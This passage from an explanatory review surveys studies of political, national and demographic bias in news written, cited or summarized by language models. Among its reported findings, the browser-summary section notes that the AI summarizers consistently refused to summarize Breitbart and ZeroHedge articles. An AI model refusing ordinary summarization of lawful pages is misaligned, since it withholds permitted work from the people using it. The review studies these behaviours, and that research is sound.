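By BERTScore, an article was closer to the overview when it came first than when it came second or third. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1, and scores did not differ between second and third place. Position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for opposing ones, a small to medium effect. Position had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or SummaC scores.

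This is modest evidence from one model and one subject. An overview can resemble the first article more closely without adopting its opinion, and Ma did not measure the overviews' slant. But the effect appeared whichever side came first, even though the prompt asked for a fair account of all sides. Ma also cites a 2024 experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of social media posts grouped by dialect could favor whichever group's posts came first. Order can therefore affect how well a summary represents a community as well as a political side.

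A model might favor the first page because search results normally start with the best match. If so, telling it that the order is random should weaken the preference. Brucks and Toubia (2025) tried this in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, using GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on tasks that involved judging similarity, and it did not reduce the effect of order. Those models are old and the tasks did not involve news, but the result suggests that the preference is more than a reasonable guess about which page matters most.

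For a news service, the effect of source order matters most when the order favors one side. Dai and colleagues canceled out the effect by running every pair of passages in both orders, but a chatbot normally answers a question once, with sources in the order its search engine supplies. A site that reaches the top of the results by writing for chatbots gets into the prompt and also has more influence on the answer.

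### The names on the sources

Models also treat the same text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write statements on 24 controversial topics and then rate how much they agreed with the statements. Some prompts gave no author, and others attributed the statement to a person of a certain nationality or to another model.

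*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's account of the experiment, reports that the four models' ratings agreed more than 90% of the time when the prompts named no author, but agreement fell sharply when they named one. All four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, rated statements lower when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, this label reduced DeepSeek's agreement by up to 75%. Most models also rated statements slightly lower when the prompt attributed them to another AI.

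The 192,000 ratings are strong evidence that an author's identity can change a model's judgment of the same text, but they do not measure how this affects news stories. If a model gave less weight to a Chinese economist's argument than to an identical one from a Canadian, its story could quote the Canadian at length and give the Chinese economist half a sentence. A reader would see the informational bias but could not tell from the story that nationality had caused it.

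In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) varied the outlet an article was attributed to, rather than its author. Six models labeled 5,773 articles left, center or right, first without an outlet's name and then with each of nine names, including *The Guardian*, BBC News and Breitbart News. Every model's labels tended to shift toward the named outlet's known politics. GPT-4.1's labels shifted less than the others', but usually in the expected direction. Invented names such as *Millennial Times* also shifted the labels in most cases, so the effect doesn't require prior information about the outlet.

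Articles without a strong slant were the easiest to shift. This matters for ordinary reporting because a neutral account of a budget vote, for example, gives the model few other cues. In the model families that Park and Kim compared, names affected post-trained versions more than base models, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that tuned models follow cues in the prompt more readily.

Their evidence on summaries is weaker. When they added an outlet's name to the prompt, the share of people and organizations described negatively in a summary changed by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures count changes in either direction and do not separate the effect of the name from random variation. At the temperature the researchers used (0.3), two summaries of the same article could differ even if the prompt stayed the same. As measured by a classifier,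 the summaries of one model, Gemma 2, shifted toward the named outlet's politics, but the effect was not consistent across models. In a small check with five people and ten articles, four of the five noticed a change in slant more often than not.

Names also affect which sources a model cites. With neutral questions, all five of Dai and colleagues' models cited the left-leaning passage slightly more often. Six search programs, which ranked the same passages without a chatbot, divided the top places almost evenly, so the imbalance arose when the models wrote and cited. The researchers then removed the outlets' names, and in another test exchanged them, so that a passage from Fox Business might carry CNN's name. These are the shares of citations that went to the passage originally from the left-leaning outlet:

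| Model | Real names | No names | Exchanged names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 52.6% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.4% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.3% | 50.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 52.5% | 50.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 55.3% | 52.1% | 48.4% |

Exchanging the names lowered GPT-4o's figure from 54.6% to 51.4%. If only the names mattered, it would have fallen to 45.4%, so most of GPT-4o's preference depended on the text. For the other four models, the names mattered more than the text, though only slightly more for GPT-4o-mini. The study's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4o, the most capable model it tested. All these effects were much smaller than that of a loaded question, which moved the shares three to five times as far as exchanging the names did.

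Other tests had similar results. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and seldom Fox News or the *New York Post*. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, which almost always cited sources outside the ten outlets the researchers had selected. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports experiments on twelve models, several of which had strong preferences for particular sources. These preferences could outweigh the content and persisted when the researchers told the models to avoid them.

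It can be reasonable for a model to consider an outlet's name. A careful editor also trusts a newspaper with a record of corrections more than a site that appeared last month, and hiding the names would make the *Kalamazoo Beacon* look as credible as any other page. The preference becomes a political bias if the model favors one of two equally reliable outlets because of its politics. Dai and colleagues did not match their outlets for reliability, so their results cannot show how much of the preference is political.

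### Thin sources and invented details

Models depend more on wording when they have less information. For *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several differently worded headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events in China. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated how serious each event was on a five-point scale. An emotional headline with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a plain one, and a positive headline lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. When the models also received the article, the bias fell by 54% to 80% but remained in all four.

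These were ratings of headlines, but systems that write news can have the same problem. If a paywall leaves only a headline and a sentence of preview text, the model receives the most emphatic part of the article without the facts that would put it in proportion. In the researchers' small comparison with 20 human readers, a negative verb made a headline seem more misleading to both people and models.

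Sometimes the pages don't contain a fact that the story needs. A person can leave a blank or phone somebody, but a model may fill the gap with whatever detail usually appears at that point in similar stories, unless its training has made it likely to admit ignorance. Because the invented detail is typical, it is likely to match a stereotype. Suppose none of the pages about the Eastmere shelter mentions the residents' ages or sex. If training articles about such shelters often mention "young men", the model may write that most of the 80 residents are young men, even if half of them are mothers with children.

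There is good evidence that models write without having the facts, including the made-up claims that Russell and colleagues found in generated newspaper articles. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes a NewsGuard audit of ten leading chatbots on controversial news topics. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard considered the drop in refusals a key cause. However, NewsGuard asked about falsehoods that were already circulating, so a chatbot could have found a false claim on a web page instead of inventing it.

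Forum AI, a company led by former Meta news partnerships head Campbell Brown, ran a larger test in 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's better-known figure, that 90% of election answers failed, combines errors, bias and poor choice of sources, so it is a poor measure of how common slant is. Chatbots have particular trouble with breaking stories, when little information is available online, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

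These audits count errors but do not record whether the invented details were typical. The claim that models invent typical details rests instead on how models choose words, and on Yahia and colleagues' finding that models tend to favor stereotypes common in their training text. A direct test would remove a known fact, such as the residents' ages, from a set of pages and compare what models wrote in its place with both the truth and the usual pattern.

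Missing information can also bias a story, even when the model invents nothing. States United found that chatbots' answers about candidates were often incomplete, which it attributed to their reliance on older data. These gaps probably hurt first-time candidates most, since they may have only a campaign page, while incumbents have years of coverage.

Citations do not reliably expose invented details, because the cited page may support the rest of a sentence but not the invented part. Forum AI found that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. An editor checking a generated draft therefore has to compare every detail with the cited page, including details that seem too ordinary to question.

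## Bias in articles that models write from prompts

Two large experiments had models write full news articles. One measured the articles' political slant, and the other how they portrayed women and Black people. Both reported substantial bias, but their most alarming figures depend heavily on how the researchers designed the task and counted the results. Some of the smaller findings are sound.

### Ten interviews and a reporter with opinions

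In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) asked seven models to turn short interviews into news articles. They based the interviews on pairs of left- and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 had written for Fulay and colleagues, keeping 31 topics, including abortion, taxation and immigration. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each statement as two first-person interview answers, one that stated the view bluntly and one that implied it.

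Before the writing task, each model compared 1,116 pairs of opposing statements and picked the one from each pair that it agreed with, found more persuasive or would vote for. GPT-4o picked the left-leaning statement 98% of the time. Only Mistral Small split its choices about evenly.

To write each article, a model received ten statements on one topic from people named Alex, Brian, Chloe and so on. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning statements was 1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 or 9:1, and the statements in a set were either all blunt or all indirect. Each model wrote five articles from each set, for a total of 10,850 articles (31 topics × 5 ratios × 2 styles × 5 articles × 7 models).

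GPT-4o then scored every article by adding up points:

- The headline counts −2 if it leans left, 0 if neutral and +2 if it leans right.
- The overall direction of the article counts the same.
- Each person quoted in line with their original view counts −1 (left) or +1 (right).
- A right-leaning person quoted as if left-leaning counts −3, and a left-leaning person quoted as if right-leaning counts +3.

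An article is classed as left-leaning if its total is below zero, right-leaning if it is above zero, and neutral only if it is exactly zero.

Yoo and Shin also measured whether a model keeps to one side when most of the people interviewed are on the other:

> persistence = share of left-leaning articles when left-leaning statements are the minority − share of right-leaning articles when right-leaning statements are the minority

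If a model wrote left-leaning articles 40% of the time when the left was outnumbered, and right-leaning articles 15% of the time when the right was outnumbered, its persistence would be 0.40 − 0.15 = +0.25. If the two rates were equal, its persistence would be zero.

| Model | Left statement chosen | Left articles | Right articles | Neutral articles (5:5 sets) | Persistence | Quotations with opposite stance |
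|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 51.5% | 37.4% | 16.5% | +0.161 | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49.4% | 47.3% | 6.8% | −0.008 | 33.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 93% | 48.6% | 46.5% | 6.8% | +0.025 | 35.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 97% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 9.7% | +0.037 | 34.4% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 51.3% | 44.8% | 8.1% | +0.071 | 33.7% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 47.6% | 41.2% | 23.9% | +0.063 | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95% | 62.1% | 34.8% | 6.5% | +0.254 | 34.0% |

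### Why so few articles were neutral

Even when the statements were evenly split, only 6.5% to 23.9% of the articles were neutral. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary news, because the prompt asked for slanted articles. Yoo and Shin summarize the prompt as casting the model as a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality", but it also describes a reporter with a personal stance who aims for "engaging, persuasive, or even polarizing articles that reflect your own political bias".

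The scoring made neutral articles even rarer. The headline and the overall direction add even numbers to the total, and each quoted person adds an odd number, so an article that quotes one, three or five people can never total zero. Suppose a report on the Eastmere vote has a neutral headline and accurately quotes the mayor, the hospital manager and the petition's organizer. Two of them support the shelter and one opposes it, so the report scores −1 and counts as left-leaning. Without the hospital manager, it would count as neutral. The models quoted between two and five people per article on average, so this probably affected a large share of the articles.

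Other tests show how much the share of neutral texts depends on the task and the scoring. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which open-weight models summarized equal numbers of left, center and right articles. Only 4% to 22% of the output was centrist, and most models produced too much right-leaning text. Summaries from the newer models that Kennedy and colleagues tested drifted toward the center instead.

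No model's articles divided equally into left, neutral and right. Yoo and Shin argue from this that their prompt did not cause the bias, but a prompt that discourages neutral articles would produce the same result. The relevant comparison is between left-leaning and right-leaning articles. GPT-4o wrote 766 left-leaning and 733 right-leaning articles, a gap small enough to be chance, and the same is true of both Qwen models. The two Mistral models leaned slightly left. Only GPT-3.5 (798 to 580) and the DeepSeek model (963 to 540) leaned clearly left, and they also had the highest persistence scores.

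The lean of those two models is the study's best-supported political result. All seven models received the same prompt and the same balance of material, so the prompt alone cannot explain why two of them leaned further left than the rest. Their lean also fits the leftward shift that Trhlik and Stenetorp measured in most post-trained models. The DeepSeek model and the 32B Qwen model started from the same Qwen 2.5 base model, but 62% of the DeepSeek model's articles leaned left, compared with 49% of Qwen's, so the difference probably arose in post-training.

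### A left-leaning model that wrote right-leaning articles

A model's choices between political statements, like its answers to a questionnaire, are a poor guide to the news it writes. GPT-4o chose left-leaning statements 98% of the time, but 47% of its articles leaned right. Mistral Small had no preference between the statements, yet it wrote about as many left-leaning articles as GPT-3.5, which chose left-leaning statements 92% of the time.

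The likely reason is that the writing prompt included interviews and an instruction to refer to them, while the choice task supplied no such material. The models generally followed the majority in the interviews. Since left and right were in the majority equally often, a model that simply followed the majority would write about as many articles for each side. GPT-4o wrote nearly equal numbers for left and right, although only 51 of its 1,550 articles were neutral.

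The choice of people to interview mattered far more to the slant of GPT-4o's articles than the model's stated opinion did. An editor who supplied nine supporters and one opponent of a policy would probably have received a supportive article, whichever side the policy was on.

### Quotations that changed sides

Yoo and Shin found that 33% to 38% of each model's quotations made a person appear to express the opposite of the view they gave, although the prompt required exact quotations to be word for word. They call these stance-flipping quotations. In their example, a speaker called Hannah makes a right-leaning statement, and the article quotes her in support of left-leaning policies.

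Suppose Hannah's statement is this one from their dataset: "I strongly oppose abortion and support strict legal limits to protect life." An invented article with a flipped quotation might read:

> "I strongly oppose strict legal limits on abortion," says Hannah, one of several residents who want to protect access to care.

Quotation marks mean that the words are the speaker's own. A reporter may choose which sentence to quote, shorten it or paraphrase it, but may not change what the person meant. Reversing the meaning of a quotation also distorts the balance of a story, because it removes a voice from one side and adds one to the other. A story that quoted five people on each side would then have six against four. Readers cannot detect the change, because the only evidence of what Hannah said is the interview, which they have not seen.

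If models did this to a third of quotations, nobody could safely use them to write up interviews. But there is a good reason to doubt the figure. Imagine that the names had become separated from the statements, so that the stance recorded for each name had nothing to do with the words in the article. The chance that a random name and a random statement come from opposite sides depends on the ratio in the set:

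| Ratio of left to right | Chance of an apparent flip |
|---|---|
| 1:9 or 9:1 | 18% |
| 3:7 or 7:3 | 42% |
| 5:5 | 50% |
| Average over all five ratios | 34% |

Six of the seven models had rates between 33.2% and 35.6%. The DeepSeek model's quotations support the same conclusion. It wrote almost two left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one, but the people it quoted had originally been right-leaning slightly more often (1,898) than left-leaning (1,853). Quotations chosen to support left-leaning articles would normally come more often from people on the left.

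This match does not prove a mistake. The models may have attached statements to the wrong people, which would also be a serious fault, or the list used for scoring may not have matched the one used for writing. Ambiguous statements are a less likely explanation, because every model had more flips with blunt statements than with indirect ones. A left-leaning article could, for example, accurately quote one of the indirect right-leaning answers on abortion, "I think society should do more to defend those who cannot speak for themselves", in a different sense. A program could settle the matter by comparing each printed quotation with the statement supplied under that name, but Yoo and Shin report no such comparison.

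Their human check cannot settle the question. Two people and GPT-4o scored the same 150 articles and agreed almost perfectly on the quotations (kappa = 0.994), but they would still have agreed if all three had worked from the same faulty list. The articles also covered only immigration, and one model, the larger Qwen, wrote all of them. The published excerpt from the scoring prompt lists the article's "ground-truth" bias, "annotated by a human", among GPT-4o's inputs. If GPT-4o received that label during the check, its agreement with people on the article's slant is little evidence that it can judge slant itself.

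Agreement this high is unusual for judgments of bias. Annotators of Fan and colleagues' human-written articles agreed far less, and specialists often disagree about simpler questions. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted the sources cited in AI answers into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and reached an agreement of 0.83 on a similar scale. Yoo and Shin asked for openly partisan articles, which were probably easier to score than ordinary news. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) found that models tend to judge political bias by how negatively a text describes the people it names, while human readers also consider who is quoted and what the text leaves out. GPT-4o also scored its own articles, so its place among the most balanced models is less certain.

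Reporters have reason to check generated quotations even if the true rate is much lower. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok's legal disputes in the United States. They found at least one hallucination, such as an unsupported claim, in 30% of the outputs. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM. These rates are for hallucinations in general rather than altered quotations, but they show that models can misrepresent documents even when given them.

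### Who appears in generated stories

The best-known study of how generated news portrays people is *Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 8,629 articles that *The New York Times* and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023, then had seven models write a new article from each headline. The models were Grover and GPT-2 from 2019, two sizes of GPT-3, a model from the company Cohere, the first ChatGPT and the smallest LLaMA. Grover received only the headline, and the other six received a plain request to write a news article with that title.

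The researchers compared each generated article with the original in three ways. At the word level, they counted gendered words such as "she" and "father" and calculated

> word-level gender bias = |women's share of gendered words in the generated article − women's share in the original|

For example, if 40% of the gendered words in the original and 25% in the generated version refer to women, the score is 0.15. For race, they counted phrases such as "Black teacher" and the names of people whose race they could determine from Wikipedia. They grouped these as White, Black or Asian and took the largest difference.

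At the sentence level, a program rated sentences about each group from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). At the document level, another program sorted the text into 250 topics. The researchers linked a topic to women, for instance, if sentences about women were unusually common in it, then compared how much of each article dealt with such topics. These are the average differences from the original articles for one of the oldest models and for ChatGPT:

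| Measure | GPT-2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, words | 0.320 | 0.154 |
| Gender, sentiment | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| Gender, topics | 0.291 | 0.245 |
| Race, words | 0.403 | 0.233 |
| Race, sentiment | 0.189 | 0.149 |
| Race, topics | 0.545 | 0.316 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that every model shows "substantial" bias. But their scores ignore direction, so an article that mentions women more than the original did also counts as biased. The scores also lack a human baseline. A Reuters reporter and a *Times* reporter writing from the same headline would quote different people, so their stories would also score above zero. Length adds to the differences, because the originals averaged 675 words and ChatGPT's versions 292. In a short article with only two gendered words, women's share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

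To look for bias against women, the researchers took the originals that contained at least one female word and counted how often the generated version had a lower female share. It did in 57% of cases for ChatGPT and 74% for Grover. This selection makes a decrease more likely. Suppose two reporters cover the same 100 events, and each writes only about women in a random half of the stories and only about men in the rest. Among the 50 stories in which the first reporter wrote about women, the second has a lower female share in about 25 and a higher share in none. Swapping the reporters gives the same result, so each would look prejudiced compared with the other. Across all 3,594 pairs of articles with gendered words, ChatGPT's version had a lower female share in 1,158, or 32%.

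The results for sentiment don't support the claim of prejudice. ChatGPT's sentences about women were more negative than the original's in 39.5% of the articles compared, and its sentences about Black people were more negative in 39.2%. The only figure above half was GPT-2's for women, at 51%.

The evidence on race is stronger because the researchers also reported the direction of the average change. All seven models raised the share of words associated with White people and lowered the share associated with Black people. The changes were +20.1 and −11.7 percentage points for Grover, and +2.4 and −1.9 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's articles differed from the originals by about 23 points in one direction or another, but the average shift from words associated with Black people to words associated with White people was about two points. A shift that small matters little in one story, but over thousands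 of stories it would make Black people less visible than they are in the *Times* and Reuters.

Since the models had only the headlines, the study mainly measures whom a model puts into a story when it has no information about who was there. That makes it a fair test of a tool that drafts from a prompt alone, but a poor test of one that works from a reporter's notes, which already contain the names.

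The researchers also asked the models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, a worldview centered on men. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests, and no other model refused any. When ChatGPT did comply, the share of its articles that gave less space to topics linked with women rose from 26% to 60%. The other models changed much less, perhaps because they were worse at interpreting the instruction. A model that follows instructions better can also produce more biased text when asked to.

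### Why other studies found less bias

*Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?* (Nah, Luo and colleagues, 2024) concluded that machine-written news is "not necessarily more biased" than human-written news. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on CNN and Fox News transcripts about abortion and immigration, then prompted them with the word "abortion" or "immigration". Graduate students marked whether each human or generated item was biased against women or immigrants.

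| Items marked as biased | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Against women, CNN | 17% | 19% |
| Against women, Fox News | 14% | 13% |
| Against immigrants, CNN | 24% | 17% |
| Against immigrants, Fox News | 33% | 23% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the test was weak. Although the researchers collected 500 items for each topic and network, their published test statistics match only about 70 coded items per group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 13 percentage points to be significant. The human transcripts were also five to nine times as long as the generated ones, which gave them more chances to contain a biased passage. At equal length, the generated news might have appeared more biased than the human news.

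The same study counted ethnic terms in the immigration stories. The share counted as referring to White people rose from 38.5% in CNN's transcripts to 74.6% in the generated versions, and from 36.6% to 68.9% for Fox News. The share for Asian people fell to just over 1%. Some of the increase in terms for White people may come from mentions of the White House, because the generated stories focused on the president's immigration plans and Nah and colleagues describe no step that would exclude "White House" from the count.

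The generated stories also covered a narrower range of subjects. In the human transcripts on abortion, "he" and "she" mostly referred to politicians such as Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while the most common references in the generated stories included "a person" and "a woman". Less common themes, such as complaints about the media's treatment of Republicans, were absent from the generated stories. Coders who look for hostile passages will miss this form of informational bias.

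In a third study, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) had six base models (Falcon, Mistral and four sizes of LLaMA) continue 13,371 *New York Times* articles. For each article, the models received the headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph. The human paragraphs contained 1.71 male pronouns for every female one, and the models' paragraphs contained between 1.64 and 1.89. Falcon's ratio was lower than the journalists', and the other five models' ratios were higher. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues caution that some of the extra male pronouns could be generic, as in "a voter must decide whether he agrees".

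They also used a classifier to label the main emotion of each paragraph. Fear was the main emotion in 10.8% of the human paragraphs and 8.3% to 9.3% of the generated ones. Disgust was the main emotion in 9.4% of the human paragraphs and 7.2% to 8.3% of the generated ones. Joy and a neutral tone were slightly more common in the generated text. Nah and colleagues found a similar difference in text about abortion: 10% of the generated items had a positive tone, compared with 1% to 3% of the human ones. A milder tone can make a story less inflammatory, but it can also make a disaster or an abuse of power seem less serious than it was.

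The three studies disagree partly because they asked different questions:

| | Fang and colleagues | Nah and colleagues | Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, 2019–2023 | GPT-2, trained further on each network's transcripts | Six base models, 2023 |
| Prompt | Headline | One word | Headline and three words |
| Human baseline | The article with that headline | Transcripts from the same network | The paragraph under that headline |
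| Main measure of gender bias | Size of the difference in each article | Share of items that people find biased | Ratio of male to female pronouns overall |
| Result | Substantial bias | No significant difference | Small male shift in five of six models |

Two of the studies tested GPT-2, and their results illustrate the effect of these choices. In Fang and colleagues' word counts, GPT-2 had the largest gender differences of any model. Nah and colleagues' coders rated its text as no more biased than human news, but in that study GPT-2 had been trained on the same transcripts that served as the baseline.

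Measures that compare individual articles also show larger differences than measures that combine all the articles. If a model adds a woman to one story and removes one from the next, both articles change but the overall ratio stays the same. The studies conflict less once the direction of the differences is taken into account. They suggest that these older models somewhat overrepresented White people and, in most cases, used slightly more male pronouns. They provide little evidence that the models described women in more hostile terms than journalists did.

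### Newer models

Tests of more recent models mostly concern other kinds of writing. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found significant gender differences in one direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in the opposite direction for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. These tests did not cover news, but they suggest that a result for ChatGPT in 2023, or for one current model, may not apply to other current models.

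Writing entertainment is closer to drafting news from a prompt. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) asked models which roles people in four countries associate with men and women, then compared the answers with the characters the models created for scripts and stories. The answers roughly matched local surveys, but the stories contained too many men. This skew was clear in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili and much smaller when the researchers asked for stories about the same countries in English. As with GPT-4o's political choices, the models' direct answers did not predict their writing. If news follows the same pattern, a test in English could miss a bias that appears when a newsroom in Lagos or Nairobi asks for copy in a local language.

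The news articles from Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish test could provide newer evidence on political bias once the researchers report the results for those articles separately. Researchers could also usefully repeat Yoo and Shin's experiment by giving current models the same ten interviews, asking for an ordinary news report, and checking every quotation against the original words.

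## Bias in summaries of existing journalism

A model that summarizes a published article is given the facts, so it has less need to invent them than a model that drafts from a headline. It can still bias the story through what it leaves out and how it rewords the rest. The best recent evidence comes from the summaries built into web browsers, which usually make political news milder. The milder wording removes much of the slant, but it affects the two American parties unequally and can make a plain finding vague.

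### How shortening creates bias

This paragraph comes from an invented news report on the Eastmere vote:

> Eastmere's council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to keep the town's shelter for asylum seekers open for two more years, at $1.2 million a year. The organizer of a petition for closure falsely claimed that thefts nearby had risen. Police records show a drop from 212 to 174 in the shelter's first year. A councilor who voted no called the shelter "a magnet for crime". The manager of the local hospital, where 11 shelter residents work, called them "the best hires we made this year".

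Here are two possible summaries:

> Eastmere will spend $1.2 million a year to keep open a shelter for asylum seekers that has become a magnet for crime. The decision comes amid growing public concern about migration.

> Eastmere's council voted 6–3 to keep its shelter for asylum seekers open for two more years. Opponents raised concerns about thefts, while supporters pointed to residents' work at the local hospital.

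Both summaries drop the police records. The first also presents the councilor's opinion as fact by leaving out who said it. Attributions are easy to cut because they take extra words. The first summary's second sentence adds context that was not in the article. Even if the public is more concerned about migration, this addition explains the vote in the opponents' terms.

The second summary contains no loaded words, but it drops "falsely" and describes the organizer's false claim as a concern, which cannot be true or false.

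### Accuracy in three browsers

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, published in July 2026, tested the summaries that browsers give their readers. The researchers sampled political articles from 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning, dated January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet, and requested the browser's standard summary. All three produced valid summaries of 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total. The researchers excluded Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two sites popular on the American right, because the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages.

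GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and checked each one against the article. It labeled a sentence "unverifiable" if the article neither confirmed nor contradicted it.

| Browser | Supported sentences | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
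| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Accuracy hardly depended on an outlet's politics. In Edge, for example, it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning ones.

Most of the errors were small, but some could bias a story. The researchers read 880 of the sentences themselves and found problems in 163. Attribution errors were the most common, appearing in 51 sentences. In one article, a single rights advocate had predicted that about 200 immigration agents would carry out pre-dawn raids in Chicago. The summary attributed the prediction to "rights advocates and local officials", which gave an activist's estimate official backing.

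Only nine sentences contained made-up claims, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the summaries checked was affected. One summary stated that Donald Trump had declined to name the cities he was targeting "due to security concerns". The article gave no reason, and the invented reason makes his refusal sound responsible.

### Which articles the browsers softened

GPT-5.2 rated each article and summary for slant and for stance toward each party. The table shows the share of slanted articles whose summaries were less slanted than the originals.

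| Article | Number | Average | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% | 34% | 21% | 30% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 20% | 24% |

The browsers seldom added slant. They gave neutral summaries to 94.7% of the 8,381 neutral articles. On average, each browser gave milder summaries to about 1,650 slanted articles and slanted summaries to about 440 neutral ones.

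The exception to this even-handedness is in the last two rows. All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Before summarizing, there were 4,203 anti-Republican articles and 835 pro-Republican ones, a ratio of 5.0 to 1. Applying the average softening rates gives:

> anti-Republican: 4,203 × (1 − 0.226) = 3,253
>
> pro-Republican: 835 × (1 − 0.412) = 491
>
> ratio: 3,253 / 491 = 6.6

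This calculation leaves out the neutral articles whose summaries gained a stance. The researchers' full counts include them:

| | Anti-Republican | Pro-Republican | Ratio | Anti minus pro, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 4,203 | 835 | 5.0 | 24.4% |
| Edge summaries | 3,371 | 470 | 7.2 | 21.1% |
| Comet summaries | 3,569 | 717 | 5.0 | 20.7% |
| Chrome summaries | 3,391 | 652 | 5.2 | 19.9% |

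Across all the summaries the ratio is 5.6, and most of the increase comes from Edge. The gap, shown in the last column, shrinks in every browser. Someone who read only the summaries would see less criticism of Republicans than someone who read the articles, but in Edge they would also see only slightly more than half as much praise. Whether Edge's summaries are "more biased against Republicans" than the articles therefore depends on whether one compares the ratio or the gap.

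In the left–right ratings, left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones by 442. That difference roughly doubled to 890 in Edge's summaries but fell to 197 in Comet's and 161 in Chrome's. By this measure, Edge made the collection as a whole less balanced, even though it made individual stories milder.

### Possible reasons for the uneven softening

The researchers looked for an explanation in 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Articles that favored a party often did so through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Critical articles tended to contain substantive criticism of a politician or policy, which a summary must include to convey the story. The researchers also noticed that anti-Republican articles usually focused on the criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles praising Republicans.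 In the full collection, 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

This probably explains part of the difference. But if summaries generally lost praise more easily than criticism, the browsers would also have softened pro-Democratic articles much more often than anti-Democratic ones. Instead, they softened both at nearly the same rate. Five articles of each kind are also too few to show how much the articles themselves contributed.

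The researchers suspect a real bias in Edge. It usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but 3.5% of the time it called the summary "neutral" instead. It did this for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. In one case, Edge presented an article's position as an open question, writing that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible", while Comet wrote that it "argues that blaming Trump" for something was misleading. The study did not examine Microsoft's instructions to Copilot, so it cannot show whether the company intended any bias.

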